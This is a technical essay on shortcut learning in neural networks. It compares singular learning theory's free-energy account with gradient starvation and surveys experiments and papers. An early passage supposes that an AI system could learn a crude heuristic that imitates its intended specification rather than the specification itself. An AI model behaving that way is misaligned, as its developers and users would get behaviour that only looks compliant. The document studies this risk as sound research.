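The formula shows that a shortcut can win even when the designers haven't made a mistake such as mislabelling examples or rewarding the wrong thing. Even if every label is right and the intended solution has strictly the lowest loss, the posterior gives the shortcut more weight below the critical sample size. The objective determines which solution eventually wins, while the complexity gap and the amount of data determine how far off that is.

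Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to aligning AI systems with human intentions. They imagine that developers describe the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and that the intended behaviour is the single best fit to these documents. This behaviour may involve many special rules, edge cases and moral distinctions, while a cruder heuristic might comply almost everywhere. The intended behaviour would then be much more complex than the heuristic and fit the training data only slightly better, and both facts increase the critical sample size. They add that developers often compress finished models to run them on phones or robots, which tends to sacrifice some accuracy for lower complexity and could push a model back towards the heuristic.

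This argument rests on plausibility, because nobody has measured the LLC of "following the specification" or of a heuristic that imitates it. The size of the complexity gap is therefore a guess. The heuristic could even be the more complex of the two, if a capable model already represents the intended concept well and would need extra parameters to encode the heuristic's exceptions. The mathematics shows that a correct objective does not guarantee the intended solution at a given sample size, but not how often real developers are in that position.

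We can use the formula to judge which remedies could work. Rechecking the labels will not help if they were already correct. More data with the same mix of examples will eventually help if the two solutions have nearly equal loss, but not if their losses are exactly equal. Adding examples where the shortcut fails widens the loss gap. Because the LLC depends on the data, these examples may also change how complex each solution is, as the added strings did in Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment.

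### What the formula takes for granted

The approximation becomes exact only as n grows without limit, but a critical sample size is a specific, finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that theory alone may not resolve it for a given system. Their own test worked at several hundred examples, but below about 400 they could no longer classify the samples reliably, and they advise against reading much into the agreement. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for large networks, the approximation's errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous, possibly exponential in something like the number of parameters.

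The formula also assumes that the shortcut is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. That may often be false in a near tie. A network that classifies birds by their background might lower its loss by giving the bird itself a little weight, in which case the shortcut is a saddle, a point with at least one downhill direction. Levine points out that the usual definition of the LLC fails at a saddle, because the volume of nearby parameters that do at least as well does not shrink to zero. Finding a replacement definition is an open problem.

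The prior has little influence when n is large. Jin proves that the LLC does not depend on the prior, provided the prior is smooth and positive everywhere. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to agents, also places the prior among the lower-order terms. At small n, the prior can still change the sample size at which the intended solution overtakes the shortcut. In the bird example with a complexity gap of 10, a prior that favoured the shortcut's region by a million to one would raise this critical sample size from about 285 to about 367. In an exact tie, a prior that favoured the intended solution could keep it ahead for any dataset a developer is likely to collect.

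The standard theory also assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption suits a randomly shuffled dataset but fits less well when developers add data in stages or when an agent's actions determine what it sees next. It also limits what the theory covers after training. A posterior that has settled on one solution will predict well on average for more data of the same kind, but so will a solution that relies on the background. Levine states explicitly that the theory does not imply that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that imitates it on the training distribution.

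Ordinary training with SGD follows one path through parameter space rather than computing a posterior. It can also reuse the same examples many times, so the number of training steps is not the number of distinct examples. Applying the critical sample size to a real training run requires also assuming that gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

### Does a low LLC mean a simple function?

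The most prominent objection to the theory is that a low LLC does not have to mean a simple function. This is the main objection in Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). The LLC depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and one can design that map so that complicated functions have many redundant parameters and simple ones have few. Skalse grants that solutions with a low LLC eventually dominate the posterior if the theory's assumptions hold. He doubts that this carries over to real networks, because the result relies on unlimited data and on a loss that is analytic, a strict form of smoothness that many common networks lack. He accepts treating gradient descent as Bayesian sampling, which he thinks it resembles closely enough.

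Skalse illustrates this with a 15-parameter model that produces polynomials. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Suppose the only data point is y = 1 at x = 1. Skalse argues that the model will favour a higher power of x over the constant function y = 1, which is intuitively the best guess, because there are more ways to change the parameters around the higher-power solution without changing the function.

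The example does not seem to work as stated. With one data point, the loss depends only on the polynomial's value at x = 1, and adjusting the constant term can always correct that value. Every perfect solution therefore has one constrained direction and fourteen free ones, so its LLC is 1/2. But the objection doesn't depend on the example. In the discussion under the essay, a defender of the theory agreed that one could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher LLC.

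The defender replied that the two sides were measuring different things. Skalse's intuition corresponds to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function, which hardly depends on the network. The LLC measures how hard it is to improve an almost correct setting within a given network. Another participant added that if real networks turn out to learn functions with a low LLC even when shorter programs exist, that would support the theory.

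By the end, little technical disagreement remained. Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's main developers, thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Both sides also expected a low LLC to go with simplicity in actual neural networks. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, also saw a gap between what people want explained and what the theory currently covers.

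A verbal description of a shortcut doesn't show how its complexity compares with that of the intended solution. "Use the background" is a shorter instruction than "recognise the bird's species", but that doesn't settle which has the lower LLC in a given network. In the bracket networks, the preferred rule changed with depth and weight decay, although the verbal descriptions of the rules stayed the same. An experimenter who calls a shortcut simpler because it is easier to describe, and then uses the formula to explain why the network learned it, still has to show that the shortcut has the lower LLC.

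*From SLT to AIT* (2025) tries to supply part of that step. It bounds the total prediction error of a Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform prior over a network's parameters. The learner's total error is at most that of any parameter setting, plus a chosen tolerance, plus the number of bits needed to locate the settings that behave almost identically to it. The bound holds for any number of examples and does not require them to come from one distribution. However, those settings must behave almost identically on every input that might occur, whereas the LLC depends only on average loss over the training distribution. A shortcut and the intended solution can therefore have the same LLC but still count as different predictors here. It is unproven whether the number of bits tracks the length of an ordinary computer program, and the essay expresses doubt that it does for polynomials.

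Skalse's own explanation of why networks generalise leads to a different prediction when both rules fit the data equally well. He argues that simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than complicated ones, and that training is roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. If that were exactly right, adding examples that both rules fit would eliminate neither, so the odds between them would stay constant as n grew. Under the free energy formula, the odds for the rule with the lower LLC keep rising. An experimenter could look for this difference by training many networks on larger and larger datasets in which the two rules always agree, but the test would work only if SGD closely followed one of the two accounts.

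## The gradient account: an early feature removes the signal for later ones

The free energy formula compares whole solutions and leaves out how a network reaches them. Another explanation for shortcuts is based on individual training steps. Examples the network already gets right with confidence barely change its weights, so once a shortcut has made most examples easy, the network has few left from which to learn the intended feature.

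Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is its answer. An example's margin m is its label times that output, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy then takes the form ln(1 + e^(−m)), known as the logistic loss, and each example's contribution to the gradient carries a factor of

1/(1 + e^m).

This is also the probability the network gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5.

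Suppose a network adds up two features, with weights u and v, and both features always match the label. If u has reached 5 while v is still near 0, every example has a margin of about 5, and the gradient on v is about 75 times smaller than at the start. The second feature still predicts the label perfectly, but learning it would barely lower the loss.

In a near tie, the examples that break the shortcut preserve some of the signal for the intended feature. Suppose they make up 5 of every 100 examples. A network that uses only the shortcut will strengthen it until the margin on ordinary examples is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Each of the 95 ordinary examples then has a factor of 0.05, and each of the 5 others has a factor of 0.95. Together they push the intended feature with a total of 9.5, compared with 50 at the start, so about a fifth of the signal remains. If only 0.5% of examples break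 the shortcut, about a fiftieth remains. This arithmetic therefore predicts a near-total block in an exact tie and a slowdown in a near tie.

Memorisation can remove even this remainder, since an exception that the network has memorised also has a large margin. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about transformers, whose later layers can memorise the training set before the attention layers have learned which symbols matter. It proves that the gradient reaching the attention layers is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, multiplied by a factor for how sensitive the later layers are to their input. If that sensitivity grows during memorisation, the gradient need not shrink as fast as the square root of the loss.

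### From frequent features to strong ones

The name gradient starvation comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a small network in which every example of one class contains a first feature, and a share q of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the probability it then gives to an input with only the second feature is at most

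1/(1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^q).

With q at 0.1 and δ at 0.0001, the bound is 72 percent, although the network assigns at least 99.99 percent probability to the correct label on every training example. Much of this effect is due to frequency. A feature present in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates, which would be enough to produce the bound. Interference from the first feature pushes the true figure below it.

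The same researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard network on them. It classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2 percent of the unaltered ones. They attributed this to frequency, because every altered image carried the brightness cue and far fewer showed any one detail such as whiskers. But brightness is also much simpler to detect than whiskers, so the experiment can't show whether frequency or simplicity was the cause.

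*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. It assumed a network so wide that its parameters barely move during training, which makes its output a linear function of them. A matrix then records how much each parameter changes the margin on each training example. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent directions, which serve as the features. A feature's strength s is its singular value, which is high if a small move along that direction changes the margins a lot. These features need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a beak.

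The network's response to feature j, written z_j, is the sum of the margins on all examples, each weighted by how much of feature j the example contains. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature j.

The main theorem covers two features of unequal strength in a two-class task, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. Each feature appears mainly in its own set of examples, but the sets overlap slightly. The final response to the weaker feature is proportional to s² times a weighted sum of the factors 1/(1 + e^m), where s is that feature's strength and m is the margin on each example. Increasing the strength of the stronger feature raises the margins on the shared examples, which lowers these factors and so reduces the response to the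 weaker feature. The effect disappears if the sets don't overlap.

The theorem describes where training ends, and doesn't show that it matters which feature the network learns first. In a linear model, cross-entropy plus weight decay has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. That minimum is also the most probable setting of the parameters under a Gaussian prior, so the theorem is consistent with Bayesian learning. Evidence that order matters has to come from experiments and from the analysis of nonlinear networks.

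*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for transformers that learn grammar before meaning because the loss curves more steeply in the directions that matter for grammar. Its analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic, in which progress along one direction has no effect on the gradient along another. In this approximation, learning grammar therefore doesn't weaken the signal for meaning, which is slow to learn from the start.

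### Limiting confidence to free the other features

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the problem with two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only horizontal position and drew its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser or architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

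Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, (λ/2) times the sum of their squares. Beyond a certain margin, more confidence adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. For a single example with λ at 0.01, that margin is about 3.4. In the linear model, the penalty also makes each example's factor independent of the others, which removes the coupling that the theorem relies on.

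The effects were large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on deliberately perturbed images rose from 30.1 to 67.7 percent, with no loss on ordinary images. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4 to 83.2 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 percent. On coloured digits whose usual colours were reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 percent.

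The digit result is less relevant to near ties than it looks, because colour was the better predictor in training. A quarter of the dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts the label 75 percent of the time, while colour predicts it 80 or 90 percent of the time. The penalty cut training accuracy from 91.1 to 70.0 percent. It was also tuned using the test conditions, as were the methods it was compared with. Pezeshki and colleagues present the result only as evidence that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

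The penalised network still had the colour shortcut. It did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4 percent, when shown colour without a digit. But it was much less confident, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

Researchers can test for interference more directly by removing the shortcut from the data and checking whether the network makes better use of what is left. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) used images of tissue samples, textiles and other textures, and removed the smoothest variations in each image, such as shading, from both the training and test sets. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percent, even on test images from the same source as the training data. Removing information should not have helped if the networks had already been making good use of the fine detail. Starvation explains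 this well, though shading may also have added noise that the networks overfitted.

### A one-input shortcut against a two-input rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the competition in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss on fresh examples at every step. The intended rule is XOR, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone gives any information about the label. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction ε of examples. The other inputs are random, and there are d inputs in total.

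In a very short first phase of training, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows by a similar percentage at each step, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the time the network's answers follow the shortcut, the XOR feature is still close to its starting value.

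Saturation slows learning for the rest of the run. Ordinary examples have large positive margins, and shortcut-breaking ones have negative margins of about the same size. The shortcut grows more and more slowly, and the growth of the XOR feature shrinks exponentially as the margins increase. The network therefore learns the shortcut first because it is simpler, and starvation then keeps the XOR feature weak.

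The theorem applies when ε is much smaller than 1/log d. After enough training for a network to learn XOR from data without the shortcut, a network trained on data with the shortcut has accuracy approaching 100 percent on ordinary examples and 0 percent on shortcut-breaking ones as d grows. The theorem does not cover longer training.

If ε stays fixed as d grows, the shortcut should stop growing once the margin on ordinary examples reaches ln((1 − ε)/ε). In simulations with 100 inputs, the XOR feature overtook the shortcut when ε was large enough. The hidden units split into one group for the shortcut and one for XOR, and the shortcut group never disappeared. For an idealised version with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived a growth rate of 2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) for the XOR feature and used it to calculate when XOR overtakes the shortcut. The last column below applies their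 formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01.

| Share of examples that break the shortcut | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Signal left for the intended feature | Time until it overtakes, in units of 1/learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 75% | 11 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 18 |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 2% | 103 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 404 |

These times are long but finite, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that networks trained on unlimited fresh data eventually succeeded. They also found that a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature still slowed learning substantially, so interference doesn't require a large difference in complexity.

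### Shortcuts without any difference in complexity

The two-number task from Nagarajan and colleagues shows that interference doesn't require any difference. Gradient descent puts weight on the less reliable number in its first steps, when every example's gradient is scaled by about the same factor and the update to each weight depends on how often its number agrees with the label. Later steps would remove that weight, but the gradients have shrunk by then, so the shortcut's share of the decision falls slowly.

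To check this in neural networks, they made two copies of every image, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. The networks relied more on the cue, even though the duplicates added no new images. This shows that frequency alone can create a shortcut. But a Bayesian learner that counted the copies as new examples would also shift towards the cue, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause.

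Nagarajan and colleagues identified another mechanism that persists however long training lasts. When a linear classifier can fit all the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. They observed that larger training sets need larger weights, probably because they contain more hard cases. Classifying every example by the intended features therefore takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the shortcut for most examples and the intended features for the few exceptions.

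Suppose the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, and fitting the exceptions alone requires weights one sixteenth as large as fitting the whole dataset. Their theorem implies that the max-margin solution must then give the shortcut a weight of at least 0.5. Reversing the shortcut therefore lowers an example's margin by at least 1, which is the entire margin of the hardest examples.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label 90 percent of the time and was ten times as large. The rest were noise. After 50,000 passes, the training loss was around a billionth, but on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time, accuracy was below 40 percent, worse than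 guessing. The classifier had used the shortcut for ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise, although it had fewer parameters than examples.

Their proof requires the exceptions to be few compared with the number of noise inputs, because each exception uses up some of the network's capacity to memorise. If the number of noise inputs is fixed, enough extra data would add too many exceptions for that condition to hold. This suggests a different reason why more data could dislodge a shortcut, which is that the network runs out of easy ways to memorise the exceptions.

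They also proved that a classifier with exactly the same margin on every example must ignore the shortcut, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Loss functions that discourage margins above a threshold reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. Spectral decoupling probably works partly for the same reason.

Even if small weights are a kind of simplicity, the LLC measures a different kind. A linear classifier's loss has no separate valleys, so the free energy formula has no competing regions to compare.

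### Networks often learn the intended feature anyway

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on shortcuts have often learned the intended feature too. The strong form of gradient starvation, in which the network never learns that feature, is therefore often false. They kept everything in these networks except the last layer, which they retrained on a small set of examples where the shortcut was useless. Retraining the last layer can only change how the network weights features that earlier layers already compute.

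On the bird task, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On hair colour, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. Even without retraining, the bird networks did well when the background was removed. A network whose training data contained no shortcut-breaking examples scored 38.4 percent on the worst group of ordinary images, but 94 percent on birds against a plain grey background.

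However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before the bird task. They may have already learned the bird features there, and starvation during later training would not necessarily erase them. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more informative test by training networks from scratch on images that joined a simple digit to a harder picture. When the digit matched the label 95 or 99 percent of the time, a retrained last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as if the digit had never been there. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Retraining the last layer still worked well if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

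*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with the method from Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. On the bird task, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with ordinary training and 90.6 percent with Sagawa's method. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1 and 90.0 percent. The features were about as good either way, and Sagawa's method had mostly changed how the network weighted them. The choice of pretraining affected feature quality much more.

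These results rule out the strong form of starvation for near ties in standard image tasks. A weaker form is still possible, in which the network computes the intended feature but gives it too little weight. We would expect this if the earlier layers learned the feature before the signal faded, or had it from pretraining, because the same shrinking factor multiplies the gradients for the last layer's weights as for all the others. In support of this reading, Qiu and colleagues found that retraining helps mainly by reducing the weights on the units that compute the shortcut.

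The strong form also remains plausible for exact ties in which the intended feature is much harder to learn, as with the cars and trucks. Retraining helps only developers who already know about the shortcut, because they have to assemble examples where the shortcut fails.

### Where the gradient and Bayesian accounts differ

Varying the share of shortcut-breaking examples and measuring how long the shortcut lasts would do little to separate the two accounts. For small ε, the loss gap in the Bayesian formula is roughly ε ln(1/ε), and the growth rate in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation is roughly twice that. As shortcut-breaking examples get rarer, the critical sample size and the training time therefore both rise steeply and in much the same way.

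Competition between features can also occur in Bayesian learning, so finding it in a network does not refute the Bayesian account. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies networks trained with added noise so that they sample from a posterior. All hidden units in these networks respond to the same remaining error. Those that happen to match the target well at the start grow and reduce that error, which weakens the signal for the rest.

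Changing the loss function is a somewhat better test. The gradient account predicts that limiting the margins will weaken a shortcut even if the shortcut and the intended rule both fit every example, and the results for spectral decoupling and equal margins agree with this. But a new loss function also defines a new posterior, which might favour the intended solution for reasons unrelated to the gradient.

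The order of the examples doesn't affect the posterior, which depends only on which examples the learner has seen. Under the gradient account, however, a network that saw the shortcut-breaking examples first could learn the intended feature while its signal was still strong, which would leave too little signal for the shortcut to be learned later. This prediction applies only to a nonlinear network that stays near what it learned first, since a linear network with weight decay reaches the same solution whatever the order.

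The gradient and Bayesian accounts differ most clearly on the effect of a feature's strength. If an experimenter makes the shortcut input ten times as large, gradient descent learns it faster, and the proof by Puli and colleagues works only when that input is large enough. In the Bayesian formula, the change divides the required weight by ten but leaves the losses and the LLCs the same. Only the influence of the prior shifts, and that matters less as the data grow. Strengthening a shortcut without changing how often it is right should therefore have a lasting effect if the gradient account is correct, and one that fades with more data if the Bayesian account is correct.

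## Whether gradient descent stays on a shortcut for as long as the Bayesian account says

The free energy formula gives the number of examples, n, at which a posterior switches from a shortcut to the intended solution. A training run has no posterior, so using the formula to predict training requires deciding which quantity in the run corresponds to n.

The number of distinct examples, the number processed and the number of training steps can differ by orders of magnitude. Sagawa and colleagues trained the bird network on 4,795 distinct images. After 300 passes it had processed about 1.4 million, counting repeats, and the number of steps was that total divided by the batch size. In the Bayesian calculation, n stays at 4,795 throughout, because repeating an image adds no new evidence. Counting repeats as new examples would make the posterior concentrate on whatever fits those particular images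 best, including a rule that memorises the exceptions, whereas a million distinct images would make memorising harder.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that SGD's preference at step t resembles the posterior's after some number of examples n, where n increases with t. If so, a run could stay on a shortcut for a while and then leave it, even on a fixed dataset. They acknowledge that SGD need not find the parameters with the highest posterior probability.

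Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) distinguish sample size from training time in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. In their analysis, the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, but the generalising one has the lower LLC, so the posterior favours it on the data the network already has. SGD still finds the memorising solution first. The formula can explain why such a run ends at the generalising solution, but not why it takes so long to get there.

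Some researchers treat SGD as approximate sampling from a posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that an earlier argument for this view assumes the loss is quadratic around its minima, which is false for neural networks because their minima are degenerate.

### A small network whose posterior is known

Chen and colleagues compared SGD with a posterior directly, using the toy model of superposition from the Bayesian section. This small network compresses six inputs into two dimensions, and a few polygon-shaped solutions account for most of its posterior. They trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near one of the square solutions, which have four corners instead of five or six. Each run made 4,500 passes in batches of 20, or 225,000 steps. They did this with 30 seeds and started another 400 runs from settings drawn from the posterior at 100 examples.

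The loss dropped suddenly between long plateaus, and the plateaus matched the same polygon solutions. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs moved from one solution to another. In each move, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as happens when the posterior switches solutions at a larger n.

Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, and some of these then moved to a slightly better pentagon. The ordinary pentagon outputs zero for the sixth input, while the better one always outputs 1/12, that input's average value. The table compares both with the hexagon. Its last column uses Chen and colleagues' version of the free energy formula, which includes a constant for the prior. Their prior favours small parameters and the hexagon needs larger ones, so this constant delays the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon.

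| Solution | Loss | LLC | Posterior weight at 1,000 examples, relative to the hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 1/1,700 |
| Pentagon with a constant output for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 1/52,000 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 1 |

With 1,000 examples, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the ordinary pentagon under the posterior. Yet Chen and colleagues never saw SGD turn a pentagon into a hexagon. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart, that a high barrier may separate them, or that the change may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

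SGD did move from the ordinary pentagon to the better one, but this went against the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the posterior favours the ordinary pentagon by about 30 to one, and by the same formula it would not favour the better one until about 1,600 examples. SGD presumably moved because the better pentagon has a lower loss. So by the Bayesian calculation, SGD moved to the better pentagon too early, and in the same small network it stayed at the ordinary pentagon when it should have left for another solution.

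Chen and colleagues propose that for every transition SGD makes, there is some dataset size at which the posterior makes the same switch. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. SGD's move to the better pentagon fits it, because the posterior switches at about 1,600 examples, although the dataset had only 1,000. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict when SGD will leave a shortcut, and it doesn't imply that SGD will follow every switch the posterior makes.

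A transition that lowered both the loss and the LLC would count against the hypothesis, because the posterior would then put more weight on the later solution at every n, apart from the effect of the constants. Chen and colleagues saw no such transition. Their evidence is weakest for moves among the simplest squares, where the predicted switches happen at such small n that the analysis was inconclusive for two of them. The LLC estimates for some squares were also negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Grokking is a harder case, since the LLC falls while the loss barely changes. The posterior could shift that way only if smaller terms in the free energy, such as the effect of the prior, favoured the memorising solution at first.

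### Transformers trained on fresh data

Training steps are easier to relate to numbers of examples when every step uses new data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes transformers trained for 150,000 steps with 1,024 new sequences per step, about 154 million in all. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule plus noise, and the rule comes from a fixed set of M rules. A network can work out the rule from the sequence alone with ridge regression, a standard method. It can also memorise the M rules and weigh them by how well they fit the sequence. This second solution is more accurate on the training distribution and, when M is large enough, more complex. Only the simpler solution works on new rules, so it is not a shortcut, but the trade-off between loss and complexity is the same as with a shortcut.

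The networks went straight to the memorised rules when M was small, but when M was between 16 and 128 they first moved towards ridge regression and then left it. The estimated LLC of the memorising solution rose with M. It passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where this detour began, as the free energy formula predicts.

The Bayesian account also predicts that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, because memorising always has a slightly lower loss. With 362 or more rules, none did. The paper considers several explanations, including too small a network, too little training, a declining ability to learn, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but its results don't show which is correct. Calculating the critical sample size would help, but that requires the LLC of the memorising solution, which none of these networks reached.

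### Three reasons for a long stay

A network may still use a shortcut late in training because, given the number of training examples, the shortcut has a higher posterior probability than the alternatives. In that case, even an ideal Bayesian learner would use it, and training longer on the same data probably would not help.

Alternatively, the posterior may already favor the intended solution, but every path to it from the shortcut first raises the loss. The network then leaves the shortcut only when the noise in SGD carries it over this barrier. More noise should make this happen sooner, whereas more data would help only by changing the shape of the loss.

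A network can also linger where there is no barrier, because the downhill slope is very small. Suppose it has moved a distance v from a flat point along the downhill direction. If the loss falls as v²/2, v grows exponentially and takes about 7 units of training time to go from 0.001 to 1. If the loss falls as v⁴/4, it takes about 500,000. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses this distinction to explain how training can be very slow even without bad local minima, with parity functions as an example. This may be partly why Qiu and colleagues' networks took longer to learn parities over more inputs. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) shows that whether a run starting near such a point reaches a minimum depends on how long it trains and on the derivatives of the loss there.

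Final accuracy would look the same whether the cause was a shortage of data, a barrier or a flat region. A shortage of data can't explain Chen and colleagues' pentagons, since the posterior had already switched at 1,000 examples, but their result doesn't show whether the cause was a barrier or a flat region.

### How long a barrier can hold a network

In full, and with T for the strength of the noise, the formula by Wang and Zhu for crossing a barrier is

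average time ≈ C · e^(h/T) · T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m − 1).

The barrier height h is the loss at the lowest pass between the regions. It usually matters most, because it appears in the exponent. In an idealised version of SGD, T is half the learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise. With h at 0.1, the exponential factor exp(h/T) is about 22,000 when T is 0.01 and about 485 million when T is 0.005.

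The next factor comes from dividing the weight of the starting region by the rate at which noise pushes parameters over the pass. At noise T, the network mostly occupies settings whose loss is within about T of the minimum. The volume of those settings scales as T^λ, where λ is the region's learning coefficient, and the pass contributes T^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters. When λ is low, this volume stays large even if the noise is weak, so the network moves around randomly inside the region for longer before it reaches the pass. If T is 0.01 and everything else is equal, lowering λ by 1 makes the average stay 100 times as long. Raising the barrier by about 0.05 would have the same effect.

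The multiplicity m adds a smaller logarithmic correction. The constant C depends on the overall size of the region and the shape of the pass. The stay is longer if the pass is narrow and shorter if it drops steeply on the way out.

If this idealised process runs long enough, it visits each setting in proportion to e^(−L/T), where L is the loss. The Bayesian weight is e^(−nL) times the prior, so 1/T could play the role of n, rather than the number of steps or examples. If the noise, and with it T, gradually fell during a run, the run would behave like a posterior with growing n, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' hypothesis requires. A falling learning rate can't explain the transformer results, though, because the learning rate in those runs rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant.

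Wang and Zhu's formula is for two regions that both have exactly zero loss. It does not give the time to leave a typical shortcut, because in a near tie the shortcut has a slightly higher loss. The formula gives only an average time, so a developer can't use it to work out how likely a transition is within a planned number of steps. It also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes a calculation for SGD in which the escape time changes with the learning rate as a power instead of exponentially. In that calculation, the escape time depends on the difference in log loss between the pass and the minimum, and therefore on the ratio of the two losses. Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut lowers the loss at the minimum, so it could make that shortcut harder to leave.

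Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a simpler idea from chemistry, that the logarithm of the time a network takes to move from one solution to another depends linearly on the difference in their free energies. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 memorised the training examples and later generalised. A straight line fitted to the results had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as support, but it explained little of the variation. The equation as printed would give a positive slope unless its constant, described as an inverse temperature, is negative. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

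Even a clear result would not have tested Wang and Zhu's formula, because the free energies of two solutions don't determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barriers as future work.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Developers who discover a shortcut often continue training on data without it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether this works. They added a small box, whose position indicated the label, to photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained networks on data in which 60 to 90 percent of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes.

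The table shows percent accuracy for networks whose original data had boxes in 80 percent of images. A network that ignored the box would score the same in the first three columns and about 10 percent in the last.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
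| All layers, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

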